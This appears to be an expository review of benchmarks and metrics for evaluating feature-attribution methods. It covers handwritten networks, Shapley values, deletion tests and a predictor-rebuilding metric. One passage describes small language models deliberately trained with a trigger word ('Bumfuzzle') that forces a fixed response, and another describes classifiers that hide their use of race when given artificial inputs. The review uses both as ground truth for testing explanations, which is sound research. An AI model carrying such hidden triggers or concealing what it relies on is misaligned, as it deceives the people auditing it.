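In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand, because training always leaves some doubt about what a model has learned. Each network has one simple behaviour, and the benchmark tests whether explanation methods describe it correctly, much as programmers use unit tests to check single functions.

Benchmarks with a known correct answer work best when the main definitions of influence agree. In one test, some variables have no effect on the prediction, so their correct score is zero. Several methods had no error, but DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity at a baseline, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero.

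When variables interact, someone has to choose how to divide the credit between them, even if the network is known exactly. Suppose a network multiplies x by 1 if a switch c is 0 and by 3 if c is 1. At x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. The benchmark first resets x to 0, which lowers the output from 6 to 0, and then resets c, which changes nothing. Its correct scores are 6 for x and 0 for c, and c would get 0 for any other input too. If we reset c first, the scores are 2 for x and 4 for c. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 4 for x and 2 for c.

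In this test, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had no error on the handwritten networks, while a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling had an error of 0.073. More samples would not have removed this error, because exact Shapley values don't match the ground truth either.

The test for conflicting variables uses the opposite order. In Lee and colleagues' example, a patient's normal temperature usually suggests a low risk but means little if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. When x would contribute 1 but c cancels it, the correct scores are 1 for x and −1 for c, because the benchmark resets c first. Resetting x first would give 0 for both. On this test, the sampled Shapley values, which should be about 1/2 and −1/2, came closer to the ground truth than gradient methods, which gave both variables zero. Each order may suit its own test, but the two tests define importance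 differently.

Another test covers variables that matter when they are zero, such as a heart rate of 0. The published formula resets a variable to 0 and records the change, so a variable that is already 0 gets a score of zero, which contradicts the test's stated purpose. XAI-Units can also build a network for any logical formula, but it supplies correct scores only for a single AND or a single OR, because other formulas, including the running example, have no obvious baseline.

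Additive functions avoid the problem of dividing credit. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, simulated sea surface temperatures at 458 points around the world and defined a regional climate variable as

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).

Each Cᵢ is a line with several bends that passes through zero at the average temperature. With an all-average baseline, the correct score of point i is Cᵢ(xᵢ). Since the effect of one point doesn't depend on the others, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and removing one variable at a time all give this score. Gradients give a different score because they measure the slope of Cᵢ, not its value. However, an additive function can't test how a method handles interactions.

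Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, designed image classifiers in which the inputs' contributions to the output are known exactly. They found that some methods highlight every copy of an object even when only some of the copies affect the output. The methods also failed to show when an image belonged to a class because something was absent.

### Enumerating every set

When a model has few variables, researchers can calculate a measure exactly by evaluating every set of variables, then use the result to test faster estimates. The SHAP values in the running example were calculated this way.

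*CAS* (2026) applies this to three yes-or-no interventions whose effects depend on six background variables. In its main scenario, for someone whose background variables are all zero, the interventions change the expected outcome by

A₁ + 0.35·A₂ + 0.55·A₃ + 0.9·A₁A₂ − 0.75·A₂A₃,

where each A is 1 if the person receives that intervention and 0 otherwise. Evaluating all eight combinations gives Shapley values of 1.45, 0.425 and 0.175, because each interaction is shared equally between its two interventions. In a scenario with interactions 1.8 times as strong, the third value becomes −0.125, although the third intervention is beneficial by itself. The benchmark compares the exact values with values calculated from a random forest that estimated the outcomes from data. A mismatch could therefore come from a badly fitted forest and not from the attribution method.

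Enumeration can also separate sources of error. A method for computing conditional Shapley values has to estimate the expected output for each set of variables, and with many variables it also has to sample the sets. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses datasets small enough to include every set, so sampling error doesn't affect the comparison of how well methods estimate the expected outputs.

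*QuadraSHAP* (2026) takes a similar precaution by having every method within a benchmark estimate the Shapley values of the same value function, for the same model and inputs. The methods can therefore differ only in accuracy and the computation they need. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't show whether the value function suits a user's purpose. For models too large for independent reference values, the paper checks whether the scores add up to the correct total. As the KernelSHAP example showed, individual scores can be wrong even when their total is correct.

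### The watermark experiment

*Feature salience* combines two of these constructions in its watermark experiment, controlling what the watermark reveals about the class and comparing the same images with and without it.

They took 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs and trained image classifiers in three settings. In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped to predict the class. In the balanced setting, half of each class had it. In the last setting, no training image had it. *Feature salience* lists several possible reasons why an explanation might highlight the watermark, with different predictions:

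- If informativeness matters most, the watermark should get the most importance from models trained in the confounded setting.
- If suppression matters, it should also get a lot in the balanced setting, where a model may use plain areas of the watermark to remove it from the animal.
- If novelty matters, it should get the most from models that never saw it in training.
- If visibility matters, it should get a lot whenever it is present, however the model was trained.

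The researchers tested five attribution methods: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the network. They divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. In all three settings, this ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent.

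The next table shows how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explains. The ranges cover the five methods.

| Factor | Confounded and balanced models | Models from all three settings |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark present in the test image | 61–70% | 45–67% |
| Training setting | 2–3% | 8–31% |

The paper's summary compares an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.45 for the watermark's presence with at most 0.03 for its informativeness, but these figures come from different columns. The gap is even larger in the first column, which isolates informativeness. In the second, the training setting matters more, because the watermark's importance was highest in models trained without it. Novelty therefore also has some effect, as the researchers acknowledge.

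They also reversed the colour scale, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones. The pictures looked the same and the models were about as accurate, but Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation now gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without it. The choice of baseline may partly explain this. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives no credit to a pixel whose value is zero, and reversing the scale changes which pixels those are. If so, part of the apparent sensitivity to visibility comes from comparing each image with a black one.

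The experiment gives some reason to doubt that the five methods' scores match the watermark's effect on the model's output, though it doesn't test this directly. On a performance scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, models trained in the confounded setting scored 0.92 on similar images and 0.79 on balanced ones, so they clearly relied on the watermark. Models trained in the balanced setting scored 0.89 on both. A good measure of reliance should easily distinguish these models, but the five methods barely did. The study used only one type of network and did not control how informative the animals were.

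If a benchmark's ground truth is an artificial lesion that stands out from the surrounding tissue, an explanation method can find it without describing the model. The researchers therefore recommend using informative features that blend into the background.

### When the model uses something else

A ground truth based on the data may not match what the model uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives this as a reason not to use ordinary photos, since a model may recognise a bird by its background. It instead uses simple shapes on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background doesn't predict the shape, so the paper counts any importance placed there as an error. But it may not be an error if the model uses the background as a suppressor.

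Designers often reply that a model with nearly perfect accuracy must have learned the intended rule. Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million examples so that their network would closely match the formula, and they say the comparison is fair only if it does. Hesse and colleagues leave out misclassified birds when they test explanations against sufficient sets of parts. Katakam also leaves out misclassified cases, which make up about 16% of the test cases in the interaction task.

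But high accuracy doesn't reveal which of several adequate rules a model uses, as the example of the copied variable showed. Clark and colleagues recognise that a model may need only some of the important pixels, so they designed their scoring to penalise omissions less than false alarms. The sufficiency test in FunnyBirds compares an explanation with whichever sufficient set it matches best. This avoids penalising a correct explanation, but it gives a full score to one that names a sufficient set the model doesn't use.

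A better reply is to check what the model uses. Sarpong and Commey describe a test for text classifiers in which researchers insert known shortcut words into the training data and confirm that the trained model uses them before checking whether explanation methods rank them highly. Measuring changes in the model's output also avoids the problem. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that a ground truth obtained this way remains well defined for an inaccurate model, which matters because their time-series classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of only 0.63.

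Even when researchers know what a model responds to, they may not know how its output depends on each word. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and both always did so in tests. But when parts of the prompt were removed one at a time to measure their importance, that word received all the importance in one version and only about 8% in the other. The version in which it received all the importance had also lost most of its ability to solve maths problems, so it was a less realistic model to explain.

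### Removed parts and artificial tasks

Removing part of an input can create the impossible cases discussed earlier. Hesse and colleagues address this by removing parts at random from half of the training images and teaching the model that every species with the remaining parts is a valid answer. They never remove the body, so no wing or beak appears without one. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid impossible rows in their table by changing a variable by only one step.

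These solutions are good for the benchmark, but they change what it tests. A network trained on birds with missing parts has learned to handle a missing beak, whereas most image classifiers have not. A method that removes parts of the input may therefore work better on FunnyBirds than on an ordinary network.

Results on artificial tasks may not carry over to real ones for other reasons. Hesse and colleagues compare their dataset to a laboratory experiment, which gives up realism for control, and recommend using it with benchmarks of natural images. Lee and colleagues respond to the concern about artificial tasks by arguing that only handwritten models guarantee a known behaviour, and that their tests copy situations found in practice, such as the fever drug. They also provide trained networks for the same tasks.

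Results on the trained networks justify this concern. In the test of conflicting variables, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the handwritten networks but 0.060 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the handwritten design blocks the gradient completely when two variables conflict, while a trained network spreads the conflict over many neurons. In FunnyBirds, the ranking of the methods also changed with the type of network. A method's failure on a simple model with an agreed correct answer, such as the DeepLIFT error, is strong evidence of a fault, but a ranking of methods is much weaker evidence of how they will perform on another model.

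## Scoring explanations, and testing the scores

Even when researchers agree on a benchmark's correct answer, they need a formula to grade each explanation, and the choice of formula can change which method gets the best grade. The two explainers from the three-variable benchmark show this. At (1, 0, 1), explainer A gives x1, x2 and x3 scores of −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8, and explainer B gives them −1/2, 0 and +1/2.

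### Grading against a known answer

If the correct answer is a list of relevant variables, we can measure how much of an explanation falls on them. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, did this for a network that answers questions about pictures of simple solid objects. If a question asks what a small sphere is made of, the correct pixels are those of the sphere. Their formula is

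mass accuracy = (sum of scores on the correct variables) / (sum of all scores).

Suppose x1 and x2 are the correct variables. Using absolute values, A gets (1/4 + 3/8) / (3/4) = 5/6 and B gets 1/2. Keeping the signs gives A 5/4, which makes no sense as a share, and leaves B without a grade because its total is zero. The formula therefore needs non-negative scores. Replacing negative scores with zero gives both A and B 0, because only x3 has a positive score. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of turning the scores for a pixel's colours into one non-negative number and reported the best result for each method. This shows what each method can achieve, but a user who doesn't know the answer couldn't make the same choice.

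Precision among the top k, the grade used earlier with k = 2, is the share of the k highest-scoring variables that are correct. It depends on how the scores rank the variables, not on the sizes of the scores, so ties can change the result. If an explainer gave x1 a score of 1/2 and the other two variables 0, its precision among the top two would be 100% or 50%, depending on which tied variable the software listed first.

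For graded influence, the usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a variable's positions in the two rankings. With ties, the tied variables share their average position, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the positions. Suppose A's scores are the correct ones and we grade B. Ranked by absolute size, the correct order is x2, x1, x3, while B ties x1 and x3 and puts x2 last, so ρ = −0.87. Ranked with signs, from highest to lowest, the orders are x3, x1, x2 and x3, x2, x1, so ρ = +0.5.

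Rank correlation works poorly when relevance is yes-or-no. If x1 and x2 are relevant and x3 is not, A separates the relevant variables from the irrelevant one perfectly but scores only 0.87, because it ranks x2 above x1 and the correct answer ties them.

Rank-biased overlap, which appeared earlier in the comparison of SHAP with nuSHAP, gives more weight to the top of a ranking. If O_d is the share of variables that two rankings have in common in their top d, a version that always gives identical rankings a grade of 1 is

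Σ pᵈ⁻¹·O_d / Σ pᵈ⁻¹,

where p is between 0 and 1. Take p = 1/2 and a correct order of x2, x1, x3. Swapping the top two variables gives 0.43, and swapping the bottom two gives 0.86. Spearman's correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

Earth mover's distance treats scores as piles of earth. It is the least work that turns one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance:

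minimum of Σ (amount moved from i to j) × (distance from i to j).

Suppose the variables are three neighbouring pixels in a row, and the correct distribution is 1/2, 1/2 and 0. A's absolute scores, as shares of their total, are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Correcting them means moving 1/6 from x3 to x1, two pixels away, so A's earth mover's distance is 1/3. B's shares are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, and moving 1/2 from x3 to x2, one pixel away, gives a distance of 1/2. This measure suits images, where crediting a nearby pixel is a smaller error than crediting a distant one. In a table of loan applications, the order of the columns is arbitrary, but swapping x2 and x3 would still halve A's distance.

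| Formula | Best suited to | Signs | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | Yes-or-no relevance | Needs non-negative scores | No effect |
| Precision among the top k | Yes-or-no relevance | No effect when ranking by size | Needs a rule at the cut-off |
| Rank correlation | Graded influence | Keeping them can change the result | Tied variables share a position |
| Rank-biased overlap | Graded influence, mainly at the top | Keeping them can change the result | Needs a rule |
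| Earth mover's distance | Either, if distances between variables mean something | Needs non-negative scores | No effect |

Other formulas also check signs. Sign agreement, for example, counts the variables that appear in both top-k lists with the same sign. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that all such comparisons are too coarse. If the correct scores are a linear model's coefficients, 0.7 and 0.3, any explanation that gives both variables positive scores and the first variable the larger one gets full marks, and it would still get them if the coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01. This is a good reason to compare sizes as well as ranks. They also object that every instance has the same correct answer, but this results from using coefficients as the ground truth. Marginal Shapley values would differ from one instance to the next.

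### Grading without a known answer

Nobody knows the correct scores for most trained models, so researchers have invented many indirect tests. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

The deletion test removes variables one at a time, starting with the highest score, and records the model's support for its original decision. If the explanation is good, the support should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts with a blank input and restores variables in the same order, so a larger area is better.

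The result depends on what replaces the deleted variables. In the running example, ranking the variables by how strongly their scores support the output of 0 gives the order x2, x1, x3 for A and x1, x2, x3 for B. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, with support going from 0 to 1.

| Substitute for deleted variables | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Average over both values | 0.50 | 0.50 |

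B does better than A when zeros replace the deleted variables, as expected given that B's scores are Shapley values with an all-zero baseline. The ranking reverses when ones replace them.

Papers even differ on whether a high or low deletion area is good. *Learn to Rank* follows the usual convention, in which a low area is good. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) records how often deletion flips the decision, so a high area is good. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares deleting variables from the highest score down with deleting them from the lowest score up. This is a useful control because both orders produce strange inputs, and only the difference between the results counts.

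Infidelity tests whether the scores predict the effect of small changes. For a random change I, it is

E[ (Σ φᵢ·Iᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ],

where φᵢ is the score of variable i. Lower is better.

Another test retrains the model after replacing the highest-scoring pixels in every training image with an average value. Researchers then compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing random pixels. Retraining lets the model adapt to the altered images. But Arras and colleagues point out that this tests a different model from the one being explained. If x2 is a copy of x1 and the original model uses only x1, removing x1 and retraining does not reduce accuracy, so x1 appears unimportant even though it is the only variable the original model used.

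These tests can also contradict one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for infidelity and two single-step tests: comprehensiveness, which removes only the chosen variables, and sufficiency, which keeps only those variables. For example, suppose a model outputs the average of "a or c" and "b and c", all three variables equal 1, and any variable we remove is set to 0. Keeping only a gives an output of 1/2 and keeping only b gives 0, so sufficiency favours a. Removing a leaves the output at 1 and removing b lowers it to 1/2, so comprehensiveness favours b.

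### Circular tests

A test that changes the input implies a definition of influence, and methods that use the same definition have an advantage. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* acknowledges that a method called Value Zeroing should in theory be unbeatable at deletion and insertion when the tests record changes in probability, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing variables. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method on the deletion and insertion scores. Good results on those tests show that the training worked, but they are not independent evidence that the explanations are right.

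*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that the optimal method under infidelity depends on the change I. If I is a tiny change to one variable, the best scores are the gradient. If I sets one variable to zero, the best scores, multiplied by the inputs, are the effects of deleting each variable. Another choice of I leads to Shapley values. The choice of I therefore largely determines which method does best in a test.

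In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those with the largest Shapley values, measured against an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues built a test that replaces random groups of factors and correlates the fall in the risk score with the share of the stated reasons in each group. With suitable weights on the groups, this test ranks lists of reasons exactly as their average Shapley values do, though the connection can be hard to see.

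They also show why that ranking may not suit an applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high use of credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the use of credit would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. Measuring single corrections has its own problem, as the "x1 or x2" example showed. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of test.

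Suppressor variables cause a similar problem. Removing one makes a model less accurate, so it looks important in deletion tests. Haufe and colleagues extend this criticism to tests that retrain the model. Suppose we add a variable x3 to the correlated-noise example that is pure noise and that the model ignores. Under the statistical association property, neither x2 nor x3 should get any importance, but an explanation that ranks x2 above x3 scores better on both kinds of test. The higher score is correct if the explanation is meant to show what the model relies on, but not if it is meant to show which variables carry information about the target.

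Rawal and colleagues tested two metrics on models that, like the COMPAS classifier described earlier, hide their use of a protected variable, such as race, by behaving differently on artificial inputs. The first metric measures how much the output changes when the variables an explanation scores highest are changed, and the second does the same for the variables it scores lowest. In ten comparisons, each metric should have given a better grade to explanations that named the protected variable than to those that named a decoy. The first metric failed to do so three times and the second seven times, probably because both, like LIME and SHAP, rely on artificial inputs.

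Their alternative, AXE, uses only real cases. It takes the variables that the explanation scores highest, finds the cases most similar to the instance on those variables, and checks whether the model's outputs for these cases predict its output for the instance. AXE passed all ten comparisons. But it has its own definition of influence, which is how well a variable's value predicts the output. In the town where postcode reveals income, AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation that named postcode, even if the model used only income.

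### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, proposed a different kind of test. If an explanation describes how a model uses its variables, we should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. They turn each explanation into one curve cⱼ per variable, showing that variable's effect at each value, and add the curves:

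g(x) = average output + Σ cⱼ(xⱼ).

The grade is how well g reproduces the model on cases that the explanation method never saw:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − average output)².

A perfect reconstruction gets a grade of 1, always predicting the average gets 0, and anything worse than that gets a negative grade. Only the overall level is fitted, so a flexible model can't make up for a poor explanation.

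Selbæk and Hammer tested four methods. Two of them, partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE), already produce curves. PDP averages the output over the other variables, and ALE adds up the changes in output over many short intervals of a variable. The other two, SHAP and LIME, score individual cases, so the researchers grouped the cases by the variable's value, normally into 20 groups, and averaged the scores in each.

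SHAP's scores for each case must sum to the model's output minus its average output, a property called completeness. An alternative test that estimated a new case's output from the summed scores of similar cases would therefore give the same grade to invented scores with the same sums.

### When adding curves is optimal

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the variables are independent, adding PDP curves gives the best additive summary of the model. No other sum of a constant and one-variable functions has a smaller mean squared error.

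The proof divides the model into a constant, the separate effects of single variables, and interactions. When the variables are independent, each interaction averages to zero given the value of any one variable, so it is uncorrelated with every one-variable function. The best additive summary is therefore the constant plus the separate effects. The PDP curves are those separate effects because, under independence, fixing a variable's value has the same effect on the average output as observing it.

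In the running example, with all eight inputs equally likely, the curve for x1 is flat and those for x2 and x3 go from −1/4 to +1/4. At (1, 0, 1) they predict 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, but the output is 0. Over all eight inputs R² is 1/2, and no additive summary can do better, because the other half of the variance comes from interactions, as the Sobol indices showed. A good explanation can therefore get a low score because the model isn't additive.

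The theorem fails for dependent variables. Suppose a model returns x1·x2, where x1 is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and x2 always equals x1. On real cases the output is x1², so a single curve for x1 could reproduce it. But fixing either variable and averaging the output over the other always gives 0, so both PDP curves are flat and R² is 0. Marginal SHAP gives each variable (x1² − 2/3)/2. These scores add up to x1² minus the average output, so the SHAP curves reproduce the model exactly and R² is 1.

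### Which methods did best

The study used 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, with four types of model: random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. Each explanation came from the training data alone. The next table gives the average R² on the real datasets. Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve for the middle column and multiplied each curve by a fitted constant for the last.

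| Method | Original curves | Shuffled curves | Rescaled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Shuffling made every grade negative, so the metric responds to what the curves contain. LIME improved most with rescaling, which suggests its main fault was making effects too small. As another control, Selbæk and Hammer built curves from the model's own predictions without using any explanation method. After rescaling, these curves scored 0.781, lower than SHAP, ALE or PDP, so grouping and averaging alone don't explain SHAP's result.

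SHAP beat PDP in 12 of the 13 real datasets, by 0.096 on average, but PDP beat SHAP in all five synthetic designs with independent variables, though only by 0.005 on average. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this change entirely to dependence between the variables. The copied-variable example shows how dependence could have this effect, but the real datasets differ from the synthetic ones in other ways too. Comparing SHAP and PDP on the synthetic designs with correlated variables would provide stronger evidence.

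Rescaling also gives a rough test for dependence between the variables. By the theorem, it can't improve PDP curves when the variables are independent, apart from sampling error. In the synthetic data with independent variables, rescaling changed R² by at most 0.4% for three of the model types and lowered it by 1.5% to 4.1% for random forests. With correlations of 0.85, rescaling raised R² by 59% for neural networks but only 3.9% for random forests.

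The method evaluates only the part of an explanation that can be expressed as a separate curve for each variable. It averages SHAP's individual scores at (1, 0, 1) with others, so it doesn't test them separately, and it gives an explanation no credit for describing an interaction correctly. Selbæk and Hammer restrict the test this way because adding curves for pairs of variables would require choosing which pairs to include.

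### Damaging an explanation on purpose

One way to test any metric is to use it to grade an explanation and a damaged copy, then check which gets the better grade. Selbæk and Hammer tested six metrics this way on the 13 real datasets. They added noise of 0.5, 1 and 2 times each curve's standard deviation and, in a separate test, shuffled the curve's values. The table shows, for each metric, the fraction of comparisons in which the original got the better grade. Choosing at random would give 0.5.

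| Metric | Noise 0.5 | Noise 2 | Shuffled | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Rebuilt-predictor R² | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 | 0.738 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 | 0.324 |

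Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of variables with their average values and correlates the change in output with the sum of those variables' scores. It did better than the new metric, but the difference was not statistically significant. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that the test may also favour the new metric, because the test damages the curves that metric uses.

The shuffled explanation usually did better on infidelity than the original. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to shuffling keeping the sizes of the effects, since infidelity depends largely on size. A mismatch of units may also contribute. When the changes are random noise, as they were here, the scores should be slopes for infidelity to work, but SHAP scores are contributions. For the model 2x with an average x of 0, the SHAP score at x = 0.1 is 0.2, but the slope is 2. Even exact SHAP scores would then have high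 infidelity, so the result is better evidence against using infidelity this way than against its formula.

Complexity and sparseness measure how concentrated an explanation's scores are, not whether they are correct. Noise tends to inflate a few scores, which makes an explanation look simpler without making it more accurate. These metrics can still help a designer who wants short explanations.

Max-sensitivity did well, but it measures only how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Noise and shuffling make the curves jagged, which it detects easily. Reversing the sign of every score would make the explanation wrong but leave its max-sensitivity, complexity and sparseness unchanged. A good test of metrics therefore needs to damage explanations in several ways.

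Studies of image models raise similar doubts. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 explanation methods using 20 metrics. For four of the methods, the metrics agreed on a rank significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. The three complexity metrics agreed with one another, but they classified compact, readable heatmaps as complex because they treat every pixel separately. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier work in which the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another. They recommend reporting several metrics and how they disagree.

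Averaging the scores from different metrics would hide those disagreements. Klein and colleagues instead rank the methods separately under each metric and report each method's average rank and its spread. This is more informative, but the average still depends on the choice of metrics. If most of them delete variables, methods based on deletion will have an advantage.

### A procedure for scoring a benchmark

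These results suggest an order of work. Suppose a bank wants to know which single changes to an application would reverse a refusal.

1. State the question before choosing a metric. Haufe and colleagues likewise start with what users need to know. "Which single changes would reverse this refusal?" has a checkable answer, while "is this explanation faithful?" does not until someone defines the word.
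2. Fix the measure, the value function if it needs one, and the permitted inputs. The bank needs the effect of changing one variable, and it should exclude impossible applicants. If the running example were its model and every input were possible, the correct answer at (1, 0, 1) would be x1 and x2.
3. Choose a grading formula that suits this answer. Here it is yes-or-no, so precision among the top k works, with k equal to the number of correct variables and a stated rule for ties. If the question were how far each change moves a numerical risk score, the formula should compare signs and sizes as well.
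4. Include controls. Random scores, shuffled scores and scores with reversed signs should all do badly. So should a method that ignores the model, such as an edge detector for images. An exact calculation of the chosen measure should get full marks, and if it doesn't, the grading formula doesn't match the measure.
5. Tune the explanation methods on separate cases, and give each the same computing budget. Otherwise the ranking may reflect how much effort went into each method.
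6. Report uncertainty across datasets and retrained models, not just across cases. Selbæk and Hammer's 95% intervals for ALE and PDP, based on repeated splits of the same datasets, are only about ±0.007 wide and barely overlap. But when they compared the two methods across the 13 datasets, the difference was nowhere near significant (p = 0.78).
7. Publish the settings and known faults. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a standard form for this, including how a method could get a good grade without being accurate. Their example for the deletion test warns that a method could pick pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, so that the model's confidence falls for the wrong reason. The form should also state which direction is better, since their example treats a high deletion area as good and the usual definition treats it as bad.
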